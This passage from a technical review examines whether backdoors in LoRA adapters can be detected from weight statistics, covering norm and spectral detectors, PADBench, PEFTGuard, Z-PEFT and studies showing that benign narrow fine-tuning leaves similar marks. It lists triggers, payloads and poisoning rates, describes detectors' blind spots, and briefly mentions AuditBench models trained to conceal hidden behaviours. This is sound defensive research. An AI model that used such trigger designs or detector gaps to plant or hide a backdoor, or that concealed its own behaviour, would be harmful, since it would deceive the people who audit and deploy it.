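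Lelle concludes that the few-directions hypothesis is "decisively rejected", because statistics such as the largest singular value divided by the mean scored close to chance. But spectral entropy, which also measures concentration, scored 0.917 in the MLP modules. Entropy was lower in the backdoored adapters, as the hypothesis predicts, and so were the two other spectral averages in the table. If the poisoned examples had simply scaled up every singular value by the same factor, entropy would not have changed. Some of the extra norm must therefore have gone disproportionately into the stronger directions.

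The low scores are also weaker evidence than they look, because with 4 adapters in one group and 30 in the other, chance alone moves an AUROC by about 0.16 in either direction. A score of 0.64 could come from a useless statistic or from one whose true AUROC is 0.75. Lelle's data support the claim that norms separated these adapters better than concentration did, but they don't rule out concentration as a useful statistic.

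### Growth by projection

Averaged over layers and adapters, all seven kinds of projection had larger norms in the backdoored group.

| Projection | Benign (× 10⁻⁴) | Backdoored (× 10⁻⁴) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query (attention) | 1.643 | 1.657 | 0.87% |
| Key (attention) | 1.639 | 1.657 | 1.14% |
| Value (attention) | 1.707 | 1.714 | 0.40% |
| Output (attention) | 1.801 | 1.826 | 1.40% |
| Gate (MLP) | 2.850 | 2.933 | 2.91% |
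| Up (MLP) | 2.221 | 2.279 | 2.61% |
| Down (MLP) | 1.645 | 1.676 | 1.87% |

These rises are tiny, but norms understate what the poisoned examples added. Suppose an update is the sum of a task part T and a backdoor part P that is perpendicular to it, in the sense that the products of their matching entries sum to zero. Then

‖T + P‖² = ‖T‖² + ‖P‖²

and a total 2.91 per cent larger than T requires a P about 24 per cent as large as T. For the value projections, where the norm grew by 0.40 per cent, P would be about 9 per cent as large. The real parts need not be perpendicular, so these are only rough guides, but a backdoor could be a sizeable part of an update whose norm has barely changed.

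The growth is also uneven. The average of the seven norms rose by about 1.7 per cent, while the standard deviation across modules rose by about 4.4 per cent. Uniform scaling would have raised both by the same percentage. Lelle first describes the signature as elevated norm distributed across modules, and later as norm concentrated in a few of them. The table fits a reading between the two, in which the rise is widespread but larger in the MLP projections. Lelle's separate intervention experiment also implicates those projections.

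### Why overriding a learned answer should cost norm

Lelle's adapters have to give opposite answers to two prompts that differ only in a short prefix. Let x be the vector that enters a module for a plain injection prompt, and x′ the vector for the same prompt with the trigger. Let g be the output direction that favours INJECTION over BENIGN, and suppose the base model gives both prompts the same lead f₀ for INJECTION. To answer correctly by a margin a on the plain prompt, and wrongly by a margin b on the triggered one, the update has to satisfy

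f₀ + gᵀΔWx ≥ a and f₀ + gᵀΔWx′ ≤ −b

Subtracting the second condition from the first removes f₀ and leaves gᵀΔW(x − x′) ≥ a + b. The left side can't exceed the product of the three norms, so

‖ΔW‖_F ≥ (a + b) / (‖g‖ ‖x − x′‖)

With a = b = 5, ‖g‖ = √2 and a distance of 10 between the two vectors, the update needs a norm of at least 0.71. A benign adapter can treat the two prompts alike, so this minimum doesn't apply to it. The more firmly the adapter has learned the right answer, the larger a is and the larger the norm needed to override it. This is a paired version of the margin bound that Evans and Tanner prove, and like the earlier derivation, it is exact only for a single module that feeds the logits directly.

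The inequality explains why a backdoor adds norm but not why the norm should spread. For that, suppose a change of size sᵢ in module i moves the answer by cᵢsᵢ. The total shift must reach M = a + b, and the smallest combined norm that achieves it is

√(Σsᵢ²) = M / √(Σcᵢ²), with each sᵢ proportional to cᵢ

If all 196 modules were equally effective, each would need only 1/196 of the change that a single module would need alone, and the combined norm would be 1/14 as large. Training isn't designed to find this minimum, but every module receives a gradient from the poisoned examples, so one would expect a small rise in many modules. The calculation doesn't explain why the MLP projections grew most, since that depends on the values of cᵢ.

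Older work on wrong labels fits this picture. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) compared image classifiers that had learned true labels with ones that had learned random labels, and the random-label networks always scored higher on norm-based measures of complexity. According to *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021), the two kinds of network can reach a similar loss, but the random-label networks need larger weights to do so. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites a similar result, that fitting noisy labels moves the weights far from their starting point.

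The comparison has limits because a backdoor's labels aren't random. In Lelle's data the citation phrase predicts BENIGN perfectly, so a model that has learned the phrase can fit the poisoned examples without memorising each one. The older results apply better to adapters trained on too few poisoned examples to learn the phrase as a rule.

### Four benign adapters and a narrow gap

The norms separate the two groups perfectly, but by a small margin. In units of 10⁻⁴, their standard deviation ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 in the benign adapters and from 1.062 to 1.119 in the backdoored ones. The gap of 0.010 is about a third of the benign range of 0.028. Lelle greatly overstates the gap by describing it as roughly an order of magnitude relative to the benign group's internal spread.

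Lelle sets the threshold at 1.052, the highest benign value. A fifth benign adapter from the same recipe would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding it and raising a false alarm. It would be less likely to reach the backdoored range, because the lowest backdoored value is about 1.7 benign standard deviations above the benign average, and about 4 per cent of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. An estimate from four adapters is very rough, but it suggests that the two groups would probably overlap after a few dozen more benign adapters, even ones with the same task and settings.

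The separation could be luck, because the adapters are not independent. In Lelle's code, one seed fixes the choice of poisoned examples, the adapter's starting values and the data order, and the 30 backdoored adapters share three seeds. If all 34 adapters were independent, pure noise would almost never rank exactly the four benign ones lowest, even across 19 statistics, because there are 46,376 ways to choose 4 adapters out of 34. But if adapters with the same seed always gave the same results, there would effectively be only three backdoored cases against four benign ones. Noise would then separate the groups perfectly, in one direction or the other, in 2 of 35 cases for each statistic, so one success among 19 would not be surprising.

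Luck seems a less likely explanation because the same statistic also separated backdoored from clean adapters in small new sets at two other ranks. On larger Qwen models, it failed at 7 billion parameters, but Lelle reports in an online comment that it worked again at 14 billion.

Matching the adapters so closely also makes a small effect easier to see. A difference of 2 or 3 per cent stands out among adapters for one task, but it would disappear among public adapters such as the two in *Audit Before You Merge*, whose norms differ almost tenfold. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, whose benign adapters came from eight datasets, found norms much less useful. Someone who downloads a single adapter has no matched benign group to compare it with unless they train one.

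### Poisoned adapters without a working backdoor

Lelle also trained adapters with fewer poisoned examples, and their norms complicate the explanation. The table below gives the standard deviation of the norms and the share of triggered injections that got through. The rows for 15 and 20 examples and the benign norm figure are averages over several seeds. The other values come from single adapters.

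| Poisoned examples | Standard deviation of norms (× 10⁻⁴) | Triggered injections let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.043 | 2% |
| 3 | 1.060 | 0% |
| 5 | 1.101 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.113 | 2% |
| 15 | 1.079 | 31% |
| 20 | 1.085 | 73% |
| 25 | 1.111 | 100% |
| 50 | 1.133 | 100% |

The adapters with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples have no working backdoor, yet all three exceed the threshold of 1.052. The one with 10 examples has a higher value than the average adapter with 20. Norms do have some relation to strength, since their standard deviation across the main 34 adapters has a rank correlation of 0.74 with a behavioural measure of how far the most effective prefix stands out from the rest. But the statistic appears to respond to the poisoned training data whether or not the data installed a backdoor.

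Catching a failed attack might be useful to a screener, but it makes it harder to tell whether backdoors themselves leave a mark, because ordinary labelling mistakes might have the same effect. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that examples whose labels human annotators had disputed produced gradients about 3.9 times larger, yet the model's loss on them rose during training. Contradictory examples can evidently have a large effect on an adapter without teaching it their labels, which is one possible explanation for Lelle's three failed attacks.

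A backdoored adapter can also have a smaller norm than a benign one. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), a study of attempts to remove backdoors from adapters, reports a total norm of 4.38 for a backdoored adapter and 10.09 for a benign one. This pair is a counterexample to Lelle only if both adapters came from the same recipe, but either way, experiments on the backdoored adapter show that its norm and the backdoor's pathway can change independently. Random noise that raised the norm to 10.09 left the pathway intact, and one epoch of retraining restored the attack's success rate to 100 per cent. Scrambling the columns of B kept the norm at 4.38 but destroyed the pathway. After one epoch of retraining, the attack's success rate was still zero, and the training loss was about the same as for an adapter trained from scratch.

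Training two further sets of adapters would show what Lelle's statistic responds to. One set would be trained on correctly labelled injection prompts preceded by the citation phrase, to measure the effect of the extra text. The other would be trained on the same number of mislabelled injection prompts without any phrase, to measure the effect of wrong labels. If the second set also crossed the threshold, the statistic would be detecting contradictory training data, and careless annotation could trigger it as easily as an attack.

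## The case that detection needs a pattern learned from many labelled adapters

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues and Lelle each chose statistics based on an idea of how a backdoor changes an update. Other researchers think that no statistic chosen in advance will be enough. They collect many adapters with and without backdoors and train a classifier to find whatever combination of features separates the two groups. The fixed-layer detector does some of this already, since it learns from labelled adapters how to weight its 20 statistics. The classifiers these researchers train use far more inputs, from tens of thousands to a billion numbers per adapter.

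The method is older than adapters. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) proposed training many networks for the same task, some clean and some with a backdoor (also called a Trojan), and training a second model, a meta-classifier, to tell them apart. The backdoored networks covered a wide range of attacks so that the meta-classifier would not depend on a single attack. The paper also tested training on clean networks alone and flagging any network that looked different from them. That sometimes worked, but in other cases the meta-classifier needed backdoored examples.

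Whole networks also provided early evidence that a learned combination of weights can succeed where a simple statistic fails. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used clean and backdoored networks from TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA. In one round of image classifiers, the average Frobenius norm did no better than chance, although a backdoored network might be expected to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier given the norm of each weight matrix separately reached 64 per cent accuracy. On the same round, a logistic regression on the individual weights reached an AUROC of 0.99 after the weights of the pretrained starting network were subtracted. The resulting differences are the same kind of object as an adapter's ΔW. The regression's AUROC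 was at least 0.89 in five of six rounds and 0.52 in the other, where the test networks and their triggers differed from those in training.

### How weak features add up

A short calculation shows how a detector can be nearly perfect when each statistic is nearly useless. Suppose that each of n features differs between benign and backdoored adapters by d standard deviations, and that the features vary independently. A single feature then has an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. Add up all n features, after flipping signs so that backdoored adapters score higher on each, and the AUROC becomes

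Φ(d√(n/2))

A single feature with an effect size of d = 0.2 gives an AUC of 0.56, which most researchers would dismiss as noise. If the features are independent, combining a hundred of them at that effect size gives an AUC of 0.92, and combining four hundred gives 0.998.

The method needs labels because the sum works only if the signs are right. If a backdoor raises the entropy of one module and lowers that of another, an average over modules hides both effects. Learning the signs takes many labelled examples. With 50 adapters in each group, the measured difference for a feature with d = 0.2 has the right sign about 84 per cent of the time, and with 200 in each group about 98 per cent. Real features are correlated, which reduces the gain from adding more of them. Even so, these figures are consistent with Huster and colleagues' finding that their method generally needed about 50 training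 networks.

### PADBench

Sun and colleagues trained 5,900 benign and 7,400 backdoored adapters for their collection, PADBench. They trained each adapter on a random subset of a dataset, with a poisoning rate of 5 per cent for the backdoored ones. Benign and backdoored adapters in the same group therefore learned the same task, so differences in clean data are less likely to explain a good score than in the fixed-layer benchmark.

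| Training data | Trigger | Payload | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (toxic-backdoors-hard) | A sentence containing "Manchester United" | Toxic text | 8,300 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | One of four, described below | "positive" | 1,750 |
| News items (AG News) | One of four, described below | "World" | 1,250 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | "no cross, no crown" | "idiot" | 500 |
| Instructions (toxic-backdoors-alpaca) | "SolidGoldMagikarp" | Toxic text | 500 |
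| Questions about images (VQAv2) | "no cross, no crown" | "BOMB" | 500 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | White square in the corner | A chosen class | 500 |

Four published attacks poison the film reviews and news items. RIPPLES inserts a rare word such as "cf" or "tq", and InsertSent inserts a fixed sentence about watching a 3D movie with friends. Syntactic rewrites the text in an unusual grammatical structure, and StyleBkd rewrites it in the style of the Bible. In the last two, the trigger is a property of the whole text, so there is no single token for an update to respond to.

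The adapters belong to nine base models, but 9,300 of them modify Llama-2-7B. Most are standard LoRA adapters of rank 256, with smaller groups at eight other ranks from 8 to 2,048. Four groups use LoRA variants. QLoRA compresses the base weights during training, and LoRA+ trains B faster than A. DoRA separates the length of each weight column from its direction, and AdaLoRA redistributes rank among modules during training.

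PADBench is less varied than its size suggests. More than 60 per cent of its adapters come from the dataset with the "Manchester United" trigger, and every attack uses the same poisoning rate. That rate is the highest of the three used in the fixed-layer benchmark, so a detector's PADBench score doesn't measure how well it would handle lower rates.

PADBench also covers a narrow set of modules. Sun and colleagues adapted the query and value projections by default, and Pitzalis and colleagues describe the collection as containing only those two. However, the inventory lists 1,500 adapters that modify the key projection, 500 of which also modify the output projection. No adapter modifies the MLP projections, where Lelle found the largest growth in norms.

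### PEFTGuard: a convolutional network on the raw updates

PEFTGuard, the detector that Sun and colleagues published alongside PADBench, classifies an adapter from its full query and value updates rather than from summary statistics. It multiplies out B and A for each update, so the resulting matrices have the same shape whatever the adapter's rank, and the arbitrary choice of factors no longer matters. It then stacks the matrices from all L layers into one tensor of size 2L × d × k. For Llama-2-7B that is 64 × 4,096 × 4,096, or slightly more than a billion numbers. A convolutional layer, which slides small learned filters over the matrices, shrinks this tensor, and several fully connected layers then classify the result as benign (0) or backdoored (1).

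Sun and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each group of adapters, using 80 per cent of the group for training and validation and the rest for testing. They repeated each run three times. When they released the work in late 2024, the results were far ahead of the alternatives. Average accuracy was between 98 and 100 per cent for every attack, adapter method and language model, and 100 per cent for every choice of attention projections they tried. On a group with the "Manchester United" trigger, 100 training adapters were enough for 97 per cent accuracy, and 200 for 100 per cent.

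The PEFTGuard paper also compares its detector with four older ones that run the model, using adapters for RoBERTa, a small language model, on film reviews. Two of the older detectors scored 50 per cent, which is chance, a third scored 76 per cent, and the 2019 meta-classifier scored 88 per cent. PEFTGuard scored 99 per cent. On Llama-2-7B adapters trained to follow instructions, the meta-classifier's score fell to 51 per cent.

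These scores contrast with TrojAI's findings. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, concludes that weight analysis works best on smaller models with a reference set. It also reports that the signs of a backdoor become statistically insignificant on large, complex models. Adapters may be an easier case because the file contains only the change and not the base model's billions of weights. But PADBench also supplies an ideal reference set, with hundreds of labelled adapters for the same task, attack and base model as the one under test.

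Replacing PEFTGuard's convolutional layer with one that averages neighbouring entries cut its accuracy on news adapters from 98 to 50 per cent and its AUROC from 0.996 to 0.742. A layer that kept the largest entry in each neighbourhood reached 89 per cent and 0.903. The entries of an update can be positive or negative, so averaging cancels most of them, while taking the maximum keeps some information about their size and about unusually large weights. Much of the signal could therefore lie in these large weights, but the experiment doesn't show whether they are a general feature of backdoors.

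A simpler explanation for the high scores is that the network may have learned to recognise one particular backdoor. Within a group, the backdoored adapters share a payload and usually a trigger, or at least a kind of trigger. Raw updates contain the singular directions as well as the singular values, so the network could learn what a backdoor that writes "World" looks like in Llama-2-7B.

### Z-PEFT: singular values for each attention head

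Pitzalis and colleagues designed Z-PEFT partly to avoid this problem. They argue that restricting a classifier to spectral features makes patterns specific to one trigger or attack harder to learn. Their method also uses the division of attention into parallel heads, each with its own slice of the projection's output. Llama-2-7B has 32 heads per layer, so each head accounts for 128 of the 4,096 rows in a query or value update.

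1. Split each query and value update by rows into one block per head. If the two updates have matching dimensions, add them together and split the sum in the same way.
2. Compute the singular values of each block with the QR shortcut.
3. Record 16 numbers per block. Eight are the largest singular values, with zeros if there are fewer than eight. The other eight are summaries: the sum of the squared values, the Frobenius norm, the plain sum, stable rank, spectral entropy, effective rank, energy concentration and excess kurtosis.
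4. Standardise every number and pass them all to a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

A Llama-2-7B adapter yields 32 layers × 3 updates × 32 heads × 16 summaries, or 49,152 numbers in all. The summaries overlap heavily, and some are simple functions of others. They are still useful because a logistic regression only adds up its weighted inputs, so it can use concentration only if the ratio of the first singular value to the total is one of the features.

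Z-PEFT needs far less computation than PEFTGuard. PEFTGuard's tensor for one rank-256 adapter takes up about 4 GiB, so 850 training adapters need about 3.3 TiB. Z-PEFT's feature file for the same adapters is 164 MiB, about 21,000 times smaller (Pitzalis and colleagues once misprint the ratio as 21.845×, with a point instead of a comma). Their machine had about 120 GiB of memory, so PEFTGuard had to load adapters from disk during training and completed almost three passes through the data within a 24-hour limit. Z-PEFT finished in 31 minutes, most of it extracting features. Processing the test adapters took Z-PEFT 14 minutes and PEFTGuard 1.2 hours.

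The table compares the two detectors' AUROCs on attacks in their training data. PEFTGuard uses a separate classifier for each row, while Z-PEFT uses a single one for all ten rows and for 13 further settings with other ranks and adapter methods.

| Setting (Llama-2-7B) | PEFTGuard | Z-PEFT |
|---|---|---|
| News, RIPPLES | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| News, InsertSent | 0.996 | 0.983 |
| News, Syntactic | 0.998 | 0.987 |
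| News, StyleBkd | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Film reviews, RIPPLES | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Film reviews, InsertSent | 0.997 | 0.992 |
| Film reviews, Syntactic | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| Film reviews, StyleBkd | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Reading comprehension, InsertSent | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Instructions, toxic-backdoors-alpaca | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Across all 23 settings combined, Z-PEFT reached an AUROC of 0.9986 and an accuracy of 97.9 per cent. On four other base models, its AUROC was between 0.991 and 1.000. Discarding every singular direction therefore barely reduced detection performance in these tests, which is good evidence that backdoored adapters in PADBench differ from benign ones in their spectra.

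The same benchmark also shows that detection depends heavily on the choice of spectral features. When Pitzalis and colleagues re-tested the five-statistic form of the fixed-layer detector, it did poorly even when the training and test adapters had the same attack. Its AUROC on news adapters was 0.45 for RIPPLES, 0.41 for Syntactic and 0.64 for StyleBkd, while Z-PEFT scored at least 0.998 in each case. This suggests that a few summary statistics from one part of the adapter are not enough. Z-PEFT covers more layers, separates the heads and records more statistics, but the comparison doesn't show which of these changes matters most.

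### What Z-PEFT's classifier relies on

A logistic regression's decision can be traced to its input features. Pitzalis and colleagues did this with SHAP values, a standard method for dividing a prediction among its inputs. Each feature's SHAP value depends on its learned weight and on how far the feature is from its average. The values add up to the difference between the adapter's predicted log-odds of having a backdoor and the average prediction.

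Most of the total came from energy concentration, kurtosis, spectral entropy, stable rank and effective rank. Norms and individual singular values usually contributed less. The proportions changed with the attack. The classifier relied mainly on concentration and kurtosis for RIPPLES, and mainly on stable rank for AdaLoRA adapters. In one correctly classified AdaLoRA adapter, stable rank alone added 4.84 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a backdoor by about 126.

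No single layer or head dominated. The value projection had the largest share, and the highest-ranked groups were mostly from the value projections of layers 20 and 26, but none contributed more than about 0.17 on average. The most important tenth of the groups supplied about 55 per cent of the total. Final scores can still be extreme. One clean adapter of rank 1,024 had log-odds of −15.55 and a backdoored one of the same rank had 16.26, and much the same families of features pushed the two scores in opposite directions. This is expected from the calculation about weak features.

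Norms played a minor role in Z-PEFT's classifier, which had to handle ranks from 8 to 2,048 and five adapter methods at once. This is compatible with Lelle, where small rises in norm stood out among adapters from one recipe. Z-PEFT's classifier missed one backdoored QLoRA adapter by a margin of only 0.04, and that adapter's norms counted towards a benign verdict and helped to cancel the evidence from effective rank.

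The attribution measures how strongly a feature affects the decision, but the published totals do not show whether backdoored adapters have higher or lower concentration than benign ones. The split among overlapping summaries is also partly arbitrary, as it was in the fixed-layer detector. Pitzalis and colleagues warn against reading the values as evidence of a causal link between a spectral property and a backdoor.

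### High scores and the question of a common signature

The success of one linear rule in 23 settings doesn't show that all the backdoors share a signature. Z-PEFT has 49,152 features, more than five times the number of Llama-2-7B adapters in PADBench, so the rule could combine several unrelated patterns, such as one that catches RIPPLES and another that catches AdaLoRA backdoors. The shifting attributions are consistent with this. Restricting the features to singular values doesn't fully exclude fingerprints either, because Z-PEFT keeps the values separate for each layer and head. A backdoor that always works through the same few heads would produce a recognisable pattern in those values, even though the features don't include directions.

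A common signature should also appear in settings absent from training. Both detectors transfer well to most new ranks and less evenly to new attacks, but they do not transfer at all from the other adapter methods to AdaLoRA.

It is also unclear what the "backdoored" label means in some groups. The AdaLoRA adapters in PADBench produced the payload for only 11 per cent of triggered inputs on average, yet PEFTGuard identified them with 100 per cent accuracy and Z-PEFT with an AUROC of 1.000. Sun and colleagues included weak attacks on purpose, since even a low success rate can do harm. But a detector that is perfect on adapters whose backdoors mostly fail is probably responding to the poisoned training data, not to a working backdoor. Lelle's norm statistic behaved the same way on adapters with too few poisoned examples. The poisoned examples in the instruction datasets also contain toxic text,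 which a classifier could learn to recognise. Adding adapters trained on the same toxic text without a trigger would test this.

Z-PEFT's accuracy figures rely on knowing how many of the test adapters have backdoors. Pitzalis and colleagues ranked the adapters by score and flagged the top n, where n was that number. They chose this rule to measure how well the scores separate backdoored adapters from benign ones, and they state that accuracy in deployment would depend on calibrating a threshold without knowing n. The rule also forces the number of false alarms to equal the number of misses, which would not hold in a real repository. If 100 of 10,000 adapters had backdoors, a detector that caught 98 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the rest would flag 98 backdoored adapters and 198 benign ones, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false.

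The benign adapters in PADBench are unlikely to show how often such alarms would occur, because they come from only seven datasets and one research group's training scripts, and none are for mathematics, code or translation. Reese and colleagues say a main weakness of weight-based classifiers is that they need a large, representative collection of both benign and backdoored models to avoid overfitting. They add that these classifiers output only a probability, without evidence such as the trigger. They suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen, then trying to reconstruct a trigger for each flagged model, which is slower but can supply that evidence.

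## The case that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the same marks

The detectors described so far compare backdoored adapters with benign ones and treat the difference as a trace of the backdoor. On the sceptical view, this interpretation is wrong even if the difference is real, because any training that teaches a model something narrow produces a concentrated spectrum or an unusually large change in a few rows of a matrix. These marks show only that an adapter learned something specific, which could be a hidden payload, a person's face or a habit of using emoji.

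### Why narrow training concentrates an update

Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, derive this effect for adapters of image generators, but the derivation applies to any module that multiplies its input by a matrix. At training step t, let xₜ be the vector that enters the module and gₜ the gradient at its output, which determines how the output should change. Gradient descent with step size η adds −ηgₜxₜᵀ to the matrix. If the training examples all call for a similar change, each gₜ is a multiple of one shared direction w plus a remainder, so gₜ = λₜw + ξₜ. The total update is then

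ΔW = −ηwaᵀ + E, where a = Σλₜxₜ and E = −ηΣξₜxₜᵀ

The first term has rank one, and E contains everything the examples do not have in common. If E's largest singular value is a quarter of the first term's, the second singular value of ΔW is at most a third of the largest, and the top output direction lies within 20 degrees of w.

This result does not depend on a trigger. It holds whether the direction w produces a backdoor payload or an image of a particular dog. It is a first-order approximation, so it explains why narrow training tends to concentrate an update but does not predict by how much.

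Adapters trained to install a single behaviour fit the pattern. AuditBench is a public set of 56 language models, each with an adapter that installs one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Each adapter was trained on documents that describe its behaviour or chat transcripts that demonstrate it, and then trained further so that the model would not admit to the behaviour. The adapters' weight updates mostly have stable ranks between 1 and 2, and in those cases one direction holds at least half of the total squared singular values.

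Keeping only that direction in every update was often enough to expose the behaviour. An AI investigator read the truncated models' answers and made ten guesses at the behaviour. For the document-trained models, the guesses included the right behaviour in 85 to 98 per cent of cases. For the transcript-trained models, whose stable ranks tended to be higher, they included it in 18 to 38 per cent. A separate adapter that taught a model 52 different biases had much higher stable ranks, and its first directions alone revealed none of the biases.

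These cases suggest that stable rank depends on how many different things an adapter has learned. The adapters are not ordinary, because someone planted their behaviours on purpose, but some of those behaviours, such as deferring to users, need no trigger. Ahnouch and Elaachak found that few directions stood out from noise in 26 public adapters, which supports the same conclusion for adapters that people share.

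### What the top directions record

*Watch the Weights* tests the idea on models fine-tuned for many purposes. Its method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and takes the 20 strongest output directions of the difference for two matrices in each layer, the attention output projection and the MLP down projection. While the model runs, a monitor computes the cosine similarity between the activations at every token and each direction, and records the lowest and highest values so far. It flags an input if its similarity to any direction falls outside the recorded range.

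The monitor flagged every triggered completion from four of five backdoored LoRA-trained models and two thirds of those from the fifth, with false alarms on fewer than 0.5 per cent of ordinary inputs. The same procedure also responded to fine-tuning unrelated to backdoors. On three models trained to forget a subject, such as Harry Potter or hazardous biology, it flagged 36 to 95 per cent of completions about the forgotten material.

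Commercial chat models gave similar results. The researchers ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and a language model summarised the conversations at the two extremes of each direction. Mathematics or formulas appeared in 5.3 per cent of Llama's summaries, and emoji in 2.3 per cent of Qwen's. All three models had directions associated with writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. The summaries alone are fairly weak evidence, since any direction has some conversations at its extremes, but a behavioural test supported the emoji finding. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50 per cent of its answers, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent.

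OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could compare it with the directions they found. Three directions concerned Midjourney, although only about 0.1 per cent of a sample of 3,000 examples did, a lower share than any poisoning rate in the backdoor benchmarks described above. Political content made up 1.7 to 3.7 per cent of the data but had no direction. So even a small amount of harmless data can evidently leave its own direction, though a larger amount does not always do so.

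The backdoor was not always in the strongest direction either. In one model backdoored through poisoned human-feedback training, the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from others was the twelfth strongest in layer 4's attention output projection. A screen of only that matrix's strongest direction would have missed it.

### Image adapters for subjects and styles

Many harmless image adapters also fit the description of a backdoor as a simple mapping from trigger to response. DreamBooth, a popular method, teaches an image generator a new subject, such as the user's dog, by tying it to a rare token such as "sks". The adapter then draws that dog when the prompt contains the token. Africa and colleagues collected records for 63,288 image adapters on a large hosting platform. Of the 13,224 with detailed training histories, 12.4 per cent used a rare trigger word. Only 22 adapters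 combined one with extra images meant to keep the model's behaviour normal when the word is absent, the combination an attacker would want.

Image adapters can also have the most concentrated spectrum possible without any backdoor. In *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*, Duszenko and Bielak (2025) trained 100,000 rank-1 adapters for Stable Diffusion on small sets of photographs of dogs, cars, fruit and similar subjects. Every update has only one non-zero singular value, so the information about the subject has to be in the directions and sizes of the updates.

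A neural network given the raw weights of 50,000 of these adapters identified, with 93 per cent accuracy, which of ten categories the training photographs belonged to. Duszenko and Bielak report almost the same accuracy from only five summary numbers per adapter, such as the mean and the maximum of all the weights. That is hard to believe, because 896 statistics computed layer by layer reached only 64 per cent on the same adapters. The result for raw weights is more plausible, but each training caption included the category's name, as in "a photo of sks dog", so the network may have detected traces of the word as well as the pictures. The layers that connect the text to the image were by far the most informative.

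Africa and colleagues come closest to the methods used for backdoors, because they work with singular directions and singular values. They aim to detect, without generating any images, adapters that produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They could not study such adapters, so they trained harmless ones and used the apparent age of people in synthetic portraits as a stand-in. They took the top output direction, u₁, from each update, concatenated these directions into one vector per adapter, and trained a simple classifier on the vectors.

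On 957 adapters in seven subject categories, including faces, birds, scenes and textures, this classifier reached an average AUROC of 0.976. In a further comparison on the same adapters, they varied what the classifier received:

| Input to the classifier | Numbers per adapter | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Top three output directions | 37,440 | 0.985 |
| Top output direction | 12,480 | 0.979 |
| Eight largest singular values per layer | 128 | 0.959 |
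| Frobenius norm per layer | 16 | 0.850 |

The third row matters most for backdoor detection. None of these adapters has a backdoor, yet 128 singular values are enough to predict fairly reliably what kind of picture an adapter was trained on. A classifier can therefore still recognise the training data when the directions are discarded, as in Z-PEFT.

Random differences in the training recipe do not explain the success of u₁. Africa and colleagues varied rank, learning rate and optimiser at random, and a classifier trained to predict those settings from u₁ scored close to chance. They report this test only for u₁, which has length one whatever the size of the update. Singular values and norms also depend on how far training moved the weights, so the settings might be easier to predict from those measures.

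Heavy tails, meaning a few entries in the weight update are much larger than the rest, are also normal in image adapters. In *LoRA-Hash*, He, Chen and colleagues measured the distribution of update entries in 500 adapters from Civitai, a site where people share adapters for artistic styles, characters and objects. The average excess kurtosis was 7.97, compared with 0 for a normal distribution. Deleting many of the small entries barely changed the images, but deleting a tiny fraction of the largest ones destroyed what the adapter had learned.

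Kurtosis is also the strongest single statistic in the fixed-layer benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.979 for the Llama family. The result from He and colleagues means that heavy tails alone are not a sign of tampering. It does not contradict the benchmark, since backdoored language adapters could still differ from benign ones in how heavy their tails are.

No published study appears to compare the weights of backdoored and clean style adapters. The nearest evidence is a smaller experiment by Africa and colleagues on adapters for people. They trained 60 adapters that learned a person's apparent age openly and 60 that showed it only when the prompt contained "sks person". A classifier separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.00. But the second group also trained on ordinary images to keep the model's behaviour normal without the trigger, so the classifier could have been detecting the effect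 of those images.

Within the backdoored group, u₁ still predicted the hidden age with an average AUROC of 0.83. Africa and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 0.33, which is correct for three-class accuracy, but chance for AUROC is 0.5. The average is still well above chance, though the 0.68 for the "youth" class is closer to chance than their comparison implies.

They also mixed ordinary face images into the training data of adapters for other subjects, without any trigger. When faces made up 5 to 10 per cent of the data, a classifier could distinguish these adapters from adapters trained without the added faces, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88. A small share of unusual data therefore leaves a detectable mark even when it installs no hidden behaviour.

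### A benign adapter that fails a backdoor test

In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) runs a forensic weight test on a benign adapter too. The test compares a suspect model with a trusted copy, measures how much each row of each matrix has changed, and converts the result into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average row. It flags a model if any row scores above 3 or if the change to any matrix has highly concentrated singular values.

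Tanveer tried it on three modified versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Modified model | Largest z-score | Matrices changed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three MLP matrices edited directly to install a backdoor | 20.43 | 3 | Yes |
| LoRA adapter trained on poisoned data | 14.64 | 196 | Yes |
| Benign LoRA adapter | 14.08 | 196 | Yes |

The threshold of 3 is very low. In a matrix with 3,000 rows, about four would exceed it by chance if the row changes followed a normal distribution. The adapters' maximum scores are more informative, and they differ by only 4 per cent. Both adapters modify the same 196 modules because they have the same configuration, so the equal number of changed matrices is not evidence of similarity.

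The comparison involves one adapter of each type. The poisoned adapter trained on 2,599 examples and the benign one on 1,299, both for three epochs, so the poisoned adapter trained for about twice as long. Tanveer warns that similar maxima do not prove that the two kinds of adapter are equivalent or that all weight-based classifiers must fail. But the result shows that a large outlier is not enough to identify a backdoor.

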